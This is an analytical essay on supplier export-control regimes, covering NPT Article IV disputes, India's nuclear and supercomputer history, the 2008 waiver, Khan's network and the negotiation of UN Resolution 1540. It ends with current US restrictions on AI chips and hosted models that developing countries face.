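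Iran makes the broadest claim. In a March 2026 working paper quoted by Pandey, it argued that parties must uphold the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without any condition or discrimination" and that this right includes enrichment. Pandey points out that Article IV neither mentions enrichment nor forbids it. By 2025, however, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, far beyond what civilian reactors need, and the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations. Other non-aligned governments, which may want only a reactor and reliable fuel, are therefore defending the same principle as Iran, whose nuclear program is the suppliers' best argument for restrictions.

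Disputes over Iran also dominated the end of the 2026 conference, the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still listed peaceful uses among the issues dividing the parties.

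Russia and China support the non-aligned complaint although both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (Shen, 2026) objected to restrictions on normal nuclear cooperation "under the pretext of non-proliferation". In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's delegate said that the treaty puts no limits on the fuel cycle or on the level of enrichment. The group decides by consensus, so both governments had accepted the 2011 limits. Russia also has a commercial reason to sound generous. Kondratenkov listed more than twenty Russian-designed reactors under construction abroad, including four in Egypt and two in Bangladesh. Those orders weaken any claim that the rules keep developing countries from nuclear electricity as such, since the restrictions apply to the technology for making fuel.

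### The suppliers' reply

The United States answered the legal argument at length in *NPT Article IV*, a speech to the 2005 review conference (Ford, 2005). Ford relied on the words "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others get nuclear weapons "in any way", so Ford argued, much as the Australia Group's members had about their own treaties, that suppliers must look for warning signs such as undeclared sites, front companies or a plant that makes little sense except for weapons. On this reading, a buyer that has broken Article II cannot demand the benefits of Article IV.

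Ford also read "fullest possible" to mean that cooperation may have limits, and argued that no party has to sell any particular technology to any other. The European Union still attached the same condition to the right in a 2026 statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Ford is right about sales, because a right to develop nuclear energy does not oblige any particular company or government to supply a centrifuge plant. The Iraqi case also weakens the non-aligned view that IAEA inspections should satisfy every exporter. But Ford used the same speech to promote a proposal by President George W. Bush under which suppliers would sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale working plants. He said compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination", but they plainly would have, since Japan could have bought such equipment and Indonesia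 could not, however good Indonesia's record. The 2011 conditions are fairer because a newcomer can at least try to meet them.

According to Ford, more than 170 NPT parties had decided they did not need enrichment or reprocessing. For most of them, the right to a full fuel cycle is a matter of principle, or insurance in case a supplier stops delivering.

### Seven years of talks on assured supply

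A country that imports its reactor fuel can lose its electricity if a foreign parliament votes to cut off supplies. From 1977 to 1980, participants in an international fuel cycle study launched by the Carter administration looked for a remedy. According to the IAEA's account, they concluded that countries could both strengthen assurances of supply and limit proliferation, and they examined the special needs of developing countries. In 1980 the IAEA's board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to work on the problem. According to a United Nations conference paper, the committee agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus and made principles of international cooperation its main topic.

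The committee never agreed on those principles and gave up in 1987. Buyers wanted terms that would hold for the life of a contract, while the main suppliers wanted to be able to add conditions or stop deliveries if a danger appeared later. A UN conference on peaceful uses in Geneva also failed to agree on principles that year. The outcome was easier for suppliers to accept than for buyers, because each supplier could still decide for itself when to add conditions or stop deliveries.

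The question was still open when the IAEA's director general commissioned an expert report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). The agency's small fuel reserve in Kazakhstan dates only from 2019. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still urging caution over guarantees of fuel supply. Its members probably fear that a country with guaranteed supply would find it harder to justify making its own fuel.

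### Fuel for Tarapur

India had already faced the dispute that the committee could not settle. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India agreed to use only that fuel in them and to allow inspections. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, even under existing agreements.

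India refused to open its other facilities, arguing that one side could not change a contract by passing a domestic law. Many Americans thought India had broken its word first, because the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 test used American heavy water, which India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. India replied that the explosion had been peaceful.

President Carter approved another shipment in 1980, and the Senate let it through by two votes. Two years later the governments agreed that France would take over the fuel supply. China later supplied fuel too. Russia did so in 2001, relying on the safety exception in the suppliers' rules despite objections from most other members. The American cut-off did not close the reactors or persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards, but it gave developing countries an example they could cite for decades of a supplier changing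 the terms after the customer had built the plant.

### A smaller Cray and the PARAM

In the 1980s India also tried to buy an American supercomputer, the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, chiefly to forecast the monsoon. The Reagan administration argued over the request for years. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the Pentagon objected that India had an active nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The objection had some merit, because weapons designers can use the same machine as meteorologists. In 1987, as a compromise, the Commerce Department licensed the less powerful, single-processor X-MP/14, which India installed at a weather centre in New Delhi.

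The Indian government also funded a machine of its own. It founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune in 1988, and in 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000. The machine linked 64 cheap processors, called transputers, from the British firm Inmos, whereas a Cray relied on one or a few very fast ones. The PARAM's peak speed of about a billion calculations a second was several times that of the licensed Cray, but programmers had to divide each problem among the processors, and many programs ran far below the peak.

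The refusal brought money and urgency to the PARAM project, but India would probably have built such machines anyway, somewhat later and with less public money. An Indian aerospace laboratory had built a parallel computer in 1986, before the licensing decision, and researchers elsewhere were also developing parallel machines without an embargo. Indian accounts nonetheless often present the PARAM as proof that denial breeds self-reliance.

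The PARAM also depended on parts that India could still buy. The United States was restricting finished supercomputers while ordinary processors remained on sale, and a later PARAM used processors from the American company Sun Microsystems. India learned to design and program large computers but not to make the chips. A country that tried the same method with AI today would face controls on the chips themselves.

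### What denial cost India

India's nuclear power programme is a better measure of the damage from supplier restrictions. Canada broke off cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, leaving the second of two reactors in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it, and it entered service in 1981, more than seven years after the first. Planners later aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but India reached less than 3,000. The restrictions don't explain the whole shortfall, because the programme had also missed its targets before 1974 and lacked money as well as imports.

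The fuel shortage of the 2000s is clearer evidence of the restrictions' effect. India could not import uranium for its home-built reactors and mined too little of its own, so by 2008 its nuclear plants were running at about half their capacity. Within about three years of the suppliers' waiver that September, they were running at close to 80%. New Indian mines account for some of the rise and imported uranium for much of the rest. Most of the reactors were the same before and after, so the comparison comes close to showing how much electricity they would have produced without the restrictions.

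Denial also forced Indian firms to learn to make almost every part of a heavy-water reactor, and India now builds such reactors to its own designs. But the country lost years of electricity generation while its firms learned. The embargo probably slowed the weapons programme as well, but India still tested five nuclear devices in May 1998.

Few other countries could have developed nuclear energy despite supplier restrictions, as India did. India had a large scientific establishment, some uranium of its own and governments willing to spend for decades. A smaller state facing the same refusals would more likely have gone without the technology, and would have had no domestic success like India's PARAM supercomputer to suggest that the refusal had helped it.

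### The waiver of 2008

In July 2005 President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade. The suppliers' 1992 rule barred this trade because India still would not accept full-scope safeguards. After three years of American lobbying, the group's 45 members agreed on 6 September 2008 to exempt India.

India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspection. It repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, aligned its export controls with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. India stayed outside the NPT, kept its nuclear weapons, and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors.

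The security case for the exemption was reasonable. Refusing trade had not brought India into the treaty, and the deal put more of its reactors under inspection. India had also been careful not to pass sensitive technology to others. A supplier that cared only about preventing the spread of weapons could have preferred a partial agreement to another thirty years of refusal.

The members exempted India by name instead of writing that reasoning into a general rule, and they published no criteria that Pakistan or Israel could try to meet. The United States wanted India as a counterweight to China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China still built more reactors in Pakistan, maintaining that an older agreement covered them.

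The suppliers' 2008 waiver gave India access to nuclear trade while it kept its weapons. Countries such as Egypt and Indonesia had renounced nuclear weapons under a treaty that linked that sacrifice to nuclear trade. After the waiver, the suppliers could still defend requiring full-scope safeguards as useful, but not as a principle that applied to everyone. Smaller countries had reason to conclude that a large market and strategic value count for more than a clean record. Still, the waiver does not show that the original controls were a pretext, since India had used a civilian reactor to make a bomb.

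Even India was shut out of the trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology three years after the waiver, because only NPT parties qualify under the 2011 limits. American companies gained little from the waiver and built no reactors in India in the following decade, partly because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to damages after an accident. Russia, which had signed its first reactor contract with India long before the waiver, had four units under construction there in 2026, according to Kondratenkov.

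### Khan's network

Pakistan faced the same suppliers as India but relied more on evasion. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974, returned home in 1975 to run the country's enrichment programme, and bought equipment through Urenco's supply chain in Europe. Export lists at the time covered goods designed specially for nuclear use, so Pakistan's buyers concentrated on industrial goods that also had ordinary uses.

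Stewart found that British officials knew of one such purchase as early as 1976. Britain decided to control the item only in October 1978, after its trade department had worried about harm to ordinary exports. It then had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one, because the suppliers' group had stopped meeting. Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978. Stewart thinks a functioning group would probably have coordinated controls on such goods. If so, the suppliers' fear of looking like a cartel made Khan's purchases a little easier, because it had helped stop the group from meeting.

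Khan later turned from buying centrifuge technology to selling it. His network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries, until the United States and its partners intercepted a cargo bound for Libya in October 2003. A factory in Malaysia had made some of the parts, and its managers said they had not known what the parts were for.

The US State Department's *2005 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* (2005) called for measures to stop new networks from replacing Khan's. Adding items to supplier countries' control lists would not have been enough. Malaysia belonged to no supplier group and had no comprehensive export-control law, so the factory did not need a licence from any of the governments that had written the rules. Only new laws in countries like Malaysia could change that, and the supplier groups had no power to require them.

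## How Resolution 1540 was negotiated, adopted and applied

President Bush had asked for such laws before the factory's role became public. On 23 September 2003 he told the UN General Assembly that the Security Council should require every UN member to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction, "enact strict export controls consistent with international standards" and secure dangerous materials. The following February he described Khan's network, including the parts from Malaysia, and urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution gave every government a legal duty to run export controls, and it is the closest precedent for a Council decision that would require every state to police AI chips or models.

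### What governments must do

In paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540, the Security Council forbade governments to support non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them (United Nations, *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation*, 2004). The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) say this definition is wide enough to include ordinary companies.

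Paragraph 2 obliges each state to adopt and enforce laws against the same activities, including attempts, assistance and financing.

Paragraph 3 requires the most work from states. They must account for sensitive materials and secure them, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports. The export controls must cover transit, transhipment and re-export, along with related financing and transport, and must include checks on end users and penalties for violations. A small country with a busy port and no chemical industry would still need a law that lets customs officers hold a container of centrifuge parts being moved between ships. It would also need officers who can recognise the parts and a court that can try the broker.

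These controls apply to the materials no matter who holds them, so they also cover state laboratories and licensed firms. Khan's network had caused widespread alarm, but Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, doubts that the definition of a non-state actor would have covered it, because it was so closely tied to the Pakistani state. Export controls under paragraph 3 would have applied to the Malaysian factory whether or not the network met that definition.

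In paragraph 4, the Council created a committee of all its members and asked states to report to it within six months. Paragraph 5, a saving clause, rules out any reading of the resolution that would change the parties' rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. In paragraph 6, the Council encouraged states to draw up control lists. Paragraph 7 "invites" states to help, on request, those that lack the laws, experience or money to comply, but the Council created no fund and set no amount of aid.

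A footnote ties the resolution to the supplier groups by defining the "related materials" that states must control as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or by national lists. "Arrangements" includes bodies such as the Australia Group. In the debate before the vote, Pakistan objected that the lists of "closed regimes" could not be imposed automatically on states outside them, but the footnote stayed. A government may write its own list, but an official who wants to show that it is adequate will naturally compare it with the suppliers' existing lists.

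### What Chapter VII makes binding

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's powers against threats to peace. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a threat exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Its decisions bind all members and, under Article 103, prevail over their other international obligations.

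Resolution 1540 was adopted under Chapter VII, but not all of it is binding. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, pointed out that only paragraphs 1 to 5 begin with "decides". Elsewhere the Council "calls upon", "recognizes" or "invites", which puts political pressure on governments but does not bind them. Even the request for reports, in paragraph 4, uses "calls upon", so failing to file a report is easier to defend legally than failing to pass the required laws.

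Without the saving clause in paragraph 5, a supplier could have used Article 103 to argue that the new duty to control exports overrode the promises of peaceful cooperation in the three treaties. The clause left the meaning of those promises unchanged. The Australia Group's members thought their licensing was consistent with the treaties, and the Non-Aligned Movement thought unjustified restrictions violated them, so each side could accept the clause without giving up its position. The clause protects only the parties to each treaty, so India and Pakistan, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gained no nuclear rights from it.

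The mention of Chapter VII also worried many governments because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier. The two countries had cited weapons of mass destruction and relied on older Council resolutions that other members did not think authorised war. *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*, an article in Arms Control Today, reports that an American official confirmed to the magazine in late March 2004 that a government that failed to comply might face threats of sanctions or military action. The official also said that no standards yet existed for judging compliance.

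By the open debate four weeks later, both sponsors were giving assurances that the resolution was not about enforcement. Britain added that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree that the resolution does not authorise force, since the Council normally authorises it with an explicit phrase such as "all necessary means". But the sponsors kept the preamble's reference to combating threats "by all means, in accordance with the Charter", which Pakistan had singled out, so sceptical governments had to rely on what the sponsors said in the chamber.

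### Six months among five governments

The United States and Britain discussed the first drafts of the resolution and then brought in France, Russia and China. According to Datan, a draft was circulating among the five permanent members by October 2003, and by December new versions appeared as often as every three or four days.

The early drafts resembled the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American project in which a group of states cooperates to stop suspicious cargoes. A draft of 16 December called on all states to cooperate to prevent "and if necessary interdict" shipments that would contribute to proliferation. China objected to "interdict", which it feared might be used to justify stopping ships at sea without a clear legal basis. It was the last of the five permanent members of the Security Council to accept the text, and did so only after the word was removed.

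Other changes made the text tougher. Between 16 and 19 December the drafters placed the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls under Chapter VII and added a duty to "enforce" the controls. By January, Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

The five permanent members introduced their draft to the full Council on 24 March 2004. The ten elected members had not helped write it, but they knew something of its contents because drafts had been leaking for months. Datan thinks the leaks were deliberate. A week later, *Nations, NGOs Resist US-UK Arms Resolution* (Deen, 2004) reported that most of the elected members were resisting the draft. Peace groups lobbied foreign ministries to demand a public debate.

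### Four minutes each

On 22 April the Council held a public debate on the draft resolution, which it rarely does. All fifteen members and more than thirty other states spoke. The chair asked delegations with long statements to hand them in and read out a shorter version. According to the Security Council's record, the Philippine delegate, who spoke first, joked about a "technical veto" on anything over four minutes. That was little time to comment on a law that the speakers' own parliaments would have to carry out, though it was reasonable for a meeting with some fifty speakers.

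Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which it then chaired. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2004) described "stiff opposition" from most non-aligned countries but expected the resolution to pass within days. Speakers from several regions wanted a commitment to disarmament, and some would have preferred a treaty that all states could negotiate. Others warned the Council not to obstruct peaceful uses of nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Few disputed the aim, and most of those present accepted that existing treaties, which deal mainly with states, left a gap in dealing with terrorists.

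India objected to the draft because it thought the Council was taking over the work of legislatures and suspected that the focus on private actors would let Pakistan escape blame. Its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, said that governments could not escape responsibility "on grounds that proliferation was the result of private enterprise", an obvious reference to Khan.

The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, told the Council that India generally supported the draft, which he presented as a further step in a process India had begun in the General Assembly. But India had three reservations. It was concerned that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" not envisaged in the Charter. It could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. It also would not accept "externally prescribed norms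 or standards, whatever their source" on matters for its parliament if those norms or standards conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty. Read literally, the last reservation would let India decide which parts of a binding decision applied to it.

### What changed between March and April

The Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) contains the draft of 24 March. Comparing it with the adopted text shows the changes that five weeks of objections produced.

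| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Text of 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Support for non-state actors | Council "calls upon" states to refrain | Council "decides" that states shall refrain |
| National criminal laws | Required | Required, "in accordance with their national procedures" |
| Security, border and export controls | Required | Required, in almost identical words |
| Weapons treaties | All states should adopt and implement them | Parties should implement the treaties they have joined |
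| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Mentioned twice in the preamble |
| Peaceful cooperation | One sentence in the preamble | The same sentence, plus a phrase in paragraph 8 |
| Saving clause for treaty rights | Paragraph 11 | Paragraph 5 |
| Life of the committee | Up to six months | Up to two years |
| First national reports | Due in 90 days | Due in six months |
| Earlier conduct | Not addressed | "Henceforth" added to the preamble |

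Some of the supposed concessions predated the objections. The sponsors had always aimed the criminal laws at non-state actors, and the saving clause was already in the March draft. The sponsors moved that clause up when they grouped the binding paragraphs at Pakistan's request. The word "interdict" had been removed before the elected members formally received a text, because China had a veto.

The committee's two-year term was requested by the European Union, which wanted serious follow-up, and not by sceptics seeking to limit the committee. The United States had at first resisted having any committee, but the sponsors agreed to quadruple the original six-month term. Pakistan also welcomed the final wording because it said "no longer than" two years, so the same phrase reassured both governments that wanted supervision and those that wanted it to end.

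India and Pakistan got what they most needed, a text that did not push them towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan also benefited greatly from the word "henceforth", which meant that the resolution did not apply retroactively. Shourie (2004), in *UNSC resolution to prevent WMD proliferation*, called this a "reprieve" for Islamabad, since Khan's sales had already taken place.

Governments worried about technology denial got much less. Despite five weeks of objections, the export-control duty did not change in substance. The new phrase in paragraph 8 makes "international cooperation for peaceful purposes" an objective of working with bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but it gives no state a claim to equipment or a way to challenge a refused licence. The preamble's statement that non-proliferation "should not hamper" peaceful cooperation was already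 in the March draft, as was the statement immediately after it that states should not use peaceful purposes as a cover for proliferation.

### Why the critics voted yes

The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records that thirteen of the fifteen members explained their positions after the vote. Akram thanked the sponsors for revising the text three times, which he said had enabled Pakistan to support it. He also said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and could not enforce the disarmament obligations of its five veto-holding members. He added that Pakistan would accept no inspection of its nuclear facilities and that it hoped treaties would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities".

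Brazil's ambassador, Ronaldo Sardenberg, agreed that terrorists might obtain such weapons and that the matter was urgent. But he saw no need to put the whole resolution under the Charter's enforcement provisions, and he regretted its narrow focus on proliferation when disarmament and peaceful cooperation also mattered. Later that year, Brazil complained in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the resolution did not reflect the balance between those goals.

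Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, said the Council was justified in acting "on an exceptional basis" because no binding international rules covered the danger. He listed what his delegation had not obtained, including a stronger reference to disarmament and a call for an early treaty on the subject, but called the text generally balanced.

The vote count probably explains why none of them held out. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. This one had eight likely votes, from its seven sponsors (the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Spain, Romania and the Philippines) and China, which had agreed to it. To defeat it, Algeria, Angola, Benin, Brazil, Chile, Germany and Pakistan would all have had to vote no or abstain. That was unlikely, because Germany and Chile supported the resolution's purpose, although they wanted better wording on disarmament. A critic could bargain for amendments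 before the vote, but its no vote would not have stopped the resolution.

A no vote would also have looked like opposition to keeping nuclear weapons from al-Qaeda, when the critics actually objected to the Council's method. By voting yes and giving a speech, they could support the aim and put their reading of the text on record for later disputes.

The resolution also required little new action from several of them. Akram said Pakistan had already fulfilled most of the requirements. Pakistan had ruled out inspections in advance, but it could accept a duty to pass laws because the Council let it write those laws itself. A proposal that required foreign inspectors in data centres would be much harder to accept.

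The fifteen votes in favour are therefore weak evidence that developing countries accepted legislation by the Council. They show that critics on the Council preferred amending the text to opposing it and being outvoted.

### May the Council legislate?

Before 2001, the Security Council used Chapter VII against particular states, conflicts or acts. It first imposed broad, lasting duties on all states in Resolution 1373, after the attacks of 11 September. It did so again in Resolution 1540, which did not follow a comparable attack.

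The legal objection is that states consented to give the Council exceptional powers to deal with threats to peace, and that a threat is something more definite than the possibility that someone might acquire a weapon. If the Council can turn any lasting danger into a worldwide law, fifteen governments can do what would otherwise need the agreement of nearly two hundred. In the open debate, India also asked "who will monitor the monitors?", because the Council would both define the rules and judge everyone's compliance.

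Defenders of the resolution can cite the UN Charter in reply. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and Article 41 lets the Council choose the measures. Neither article requires a threat to come from a named country or to have an end date. This is a good answer to the narrow question of legal power. No court has routine authority to overrule the Council, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat an adopted resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and finds otherwise.

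The sponsors also argued, much less convincingly, that the Council was not really legislating because each government would write its own laws. Many treaties leave governments to draft national laws too, and they are still sources of law. Spain had sponsored the resolution, and its ambassador, Inocencio Arias, said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community".

The sponsors' better argument was urgency. By April 2004, negotiators at the General Assembly had worked on a treaty against nuclear terrorism for about six years and were stuck. They finished in April 2005, less than a year after the vote. Critics could fairly say that a universal negotiation had succeeded, but nobody could have counted on that in 2004. The treaty also covers only nuclear terrorism and binds only the states that join it.

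Defenders also cite the open debate and the unanimous vote, and the consultation was unusually broad for the Council. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, who are broadly sympathetic to the resolution, acknowledge that the open meeting led to very few amendments and that the "real" negotiations took place behind closed doors. The objection about representation therefore holds even if the objection about legal power fails. Governments that lost the argument in 2004 could still decide how much effort to put into implementing the resolution.

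### Reports and renewals

First reports were due by 28 October 2004. Many came in late, but by the spring of 2005 the committee had received reports from 112 of the UN's 191 members. Datan considered this a relatively high response. Britain had circulated its own report as a model, and the committee had hired four experts to read the submissions. By April 2006, 129 members had reported. Most of the 62 that had not were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. By the committee's 2016 review, 176 of 193 members had reported.

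A report is a letter describing what a government has done or plans to do, and a ministry can write one without changing any law. The committee's experts therefore keep a table of the laws and regulations they can find for each country. The tables are a better guide than the reports, but they cannot show whether a country enforces its laws, for example by having customs officers inspect containers.

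The Council created the committee in 2004 for "no longer than two years" but renewed it for two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. After two short extensions, it renewed the mandate in November 2022 until 30 November 2032, 28 years after the committee was created. In 2004 Germany had hoped that the committee and the resolution would fulfil their task within the first term, and Pakistan had hoped that treaties would replace them, but no general treaty has done so. If the Council offered a temporary AI control, a government would have good reason to ask what would happen when the term expired.

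The renewals suggest that opposition to the committee's existence faded, at least on the Council. Its work was mostly technical and posed little threat to states. Its experts compared laws and matched requests for help with offers, and no state was sanctioned merely for lacking an export-control statute.

### Unwilling, unable or uninterested

At a Council debate in February 2007, governments gave different reasons for slow progress. South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that reporting could be difficult for small states, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. New Zealand, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said small countries needed help with staff and resources. Japan and Pakistan thought the committee had reached the limit of the assistance it could give.

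Others objected to the resolution itself. Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might be used to undermine the Charter, and Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role. Indonesia gave both kinds of reason in the same debate. A government that dislikes a rule has an incentive to say it lacks the resources to comply, because that is more polite than refusing, so its explanation alone cannot show which reason matters more.

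The loudest critics of the resolution were not the worst at applying it, which suggests that principled refusal was not the main cause of weak application. Pakistan passed an export-control law for nuclear and biological goods in September 2004. India, which had refused to accept outside standards, passed its own act on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN said that India's annual General Assembly resolution on terrorists and such weapons now took note of Resolution 1540. Both countries had their own reasons to legislate, since they had weapons programmes to protect and reputations to improve.

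The states that failed to report were mostly poor or very small, and few of them had led the opposition. A Pacific island state with a handful of government lawyers may reasonably give a fisheries law priority over one on centrifuge parts. Lack of capacity is a more likely explanation than opposition in such cases, and money and draft laws should help. North Korea had also not reported by 2016, but legal training would not have changed that.

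Malaysia was slow to act probably because it had little reason to hurry, not because it refused or lacked the means. It did not reject the resolution, and it had a capable civil service, a large trading economy and direct experience of Khan's network. Yet it passed a comprehensive export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, only in 2010, six years after the vote. Licensing had obvious costs for a country that earned part of its income by moving foreign goods through its ports, and the benefits went largely to others.

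## Restrictions on AI chips and models that developing countries already face

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act eventually served American policy when the trade ministry used it in July 2025 to require a permit for sending American AI chips on to another country. Sixteen months later, the United States nevertheless put Malaysia on a list of five countries where most buyers need an American licence for such chips. By then it had also announced and abandoned a quota on chip sales to most of the world, and had barred foreigners from two American AI models.

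### Fifty thousand chips per country

The quota came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published five days before it left office. The framework combined limits on advanced chips with a new control on the weights (trained parameters) of the most capable closed models, but it did not restrict open-weight models.

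Eighteen partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect refusals. Some 150 countries in between each got a quota.

Each country's quota for the whole period from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 15,800 units.

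A single American site can hold many times the national quota. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, due for completion in 2026. At roughly 40,000 units each, those chips would total 16 billion units, or about twenty national quotas. The quota also did not vary with population, so it allowed one H100 for about every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg.

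Middle-tier countries such as India and Brazil had several ways past the limit, but nearly all of them required American approval. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the limit. A company from a middle-tier country could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years if it met American security standards, and a government that signed an agreement with the United States could double its national quota. American cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation to place up to 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

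American officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the training of the most powerful models in places that would guard those models. A quota limits smuggling because front companies can't divert more chips than a country receives. But it is a crude way to judge buyers, because an honest data-centre company has to share the quota with the front companies.

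Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Bureau complained at the time that the framework would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, but did not remove it from its regulations until November 2026.

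The US government had thus accepted the complaint about unequal treatment, at least as a description of the previous administration's policy. But the middle tier also included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, so the framework did not divide rich countries from poor ones. The quota never stopped a sale, so the most harm a developing country could claim is that investors spent four months having to plan for a limit that never took effect.

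### Two models and a "kill switch"

In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic. Access was then cut off worldwide but has since been restored.

A rule based on nationality is awkward to apply to an online service. The company usually knows a customer's billing address but not their nationality, and many people who use an American model inside the United States are foreign nationals. Cutting everyone off may be the only quick way for a company to be sure it is complying.

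India complained directly to the United States about a "kill switch" and says it received an assurance. Indian officials have reason to want more, since even the written American promise to fuel the Tarapur reactors did not last. An assurance to India also does not cover Indonesia or Kenya, which would each have to ask for their own.

The cut-off fits the charge of denial better than the quota does. It interrupted existing uses without assessing individual users, so a hospital in Chennai lost access on the same terms as a criminal gang. But the directive did not single out developing countries, since it also covered other foreign nationals, such as British and Japanese users. The lasting harm was probably small because access returned, though a government considering running its tax office on a hosted American model now has to plan for losing it.

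The US government can have good reason to restrict who uses a hosted model, for example if the model can break into the computers of a bank or a power company. But a user's nationality is weak evidence of whether they would misuse it. Identity checks and limits on the riskiest functions would target misuse more precisely, although an official who fears an imminent attack may not have time to set them up.

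A Malaysian data centre that fails to get its next chip licence can keep running the chips it already owns, whereas a customer of a hosted model owns no part of it and can lose the whole service in an afternoon. The Diffusion Framework had at least defined which model weights needed a licence, but in November 2026 the Bureau deleted that category along with most of the framework.

### Which partners count as trusted

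Countries may avoid further restrictions if they are recognised as friends. The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, has discussed access for "trusted partners". This could benefit countries outside the group, but none of the seven is a developing country. If the G7 alone decides who is trusted, outsiders, even those it approves, will have the same complaint they had about the Australia Group, that they had no say in writing the rules.

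Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025, looks more open. Its members agree to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chipmaking to data centres. Singapore signed at the start, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

The three have fared differently since. India was cut off in June despite its membership, and Singapore was one of the five countries on the November list. But in July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced "enhanced favorable treatment" for the Emirates. It moved the country from Groups D:3 and D:4, which mark American concern about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, to Group A:5, which is for close partners and qualifies for more license exceptions.

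Signing the declaration evidently does not bring an exemption by itself. The Emirates also had a bilateral deal with large investments attached. They may also have tightened their controls on re-exports, which would be a proper security reason for the change. Seeing whether Malaysia got the same treatment after taking the same precautions, but without the investments, would help show whether security was the reason.

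### Chinese customers in other countries' data centres

The Bureau filed its new chip rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Part of it covers remote use, which controls on shipments had not reached. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau concluded that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The Bureau took the same position in 2014.

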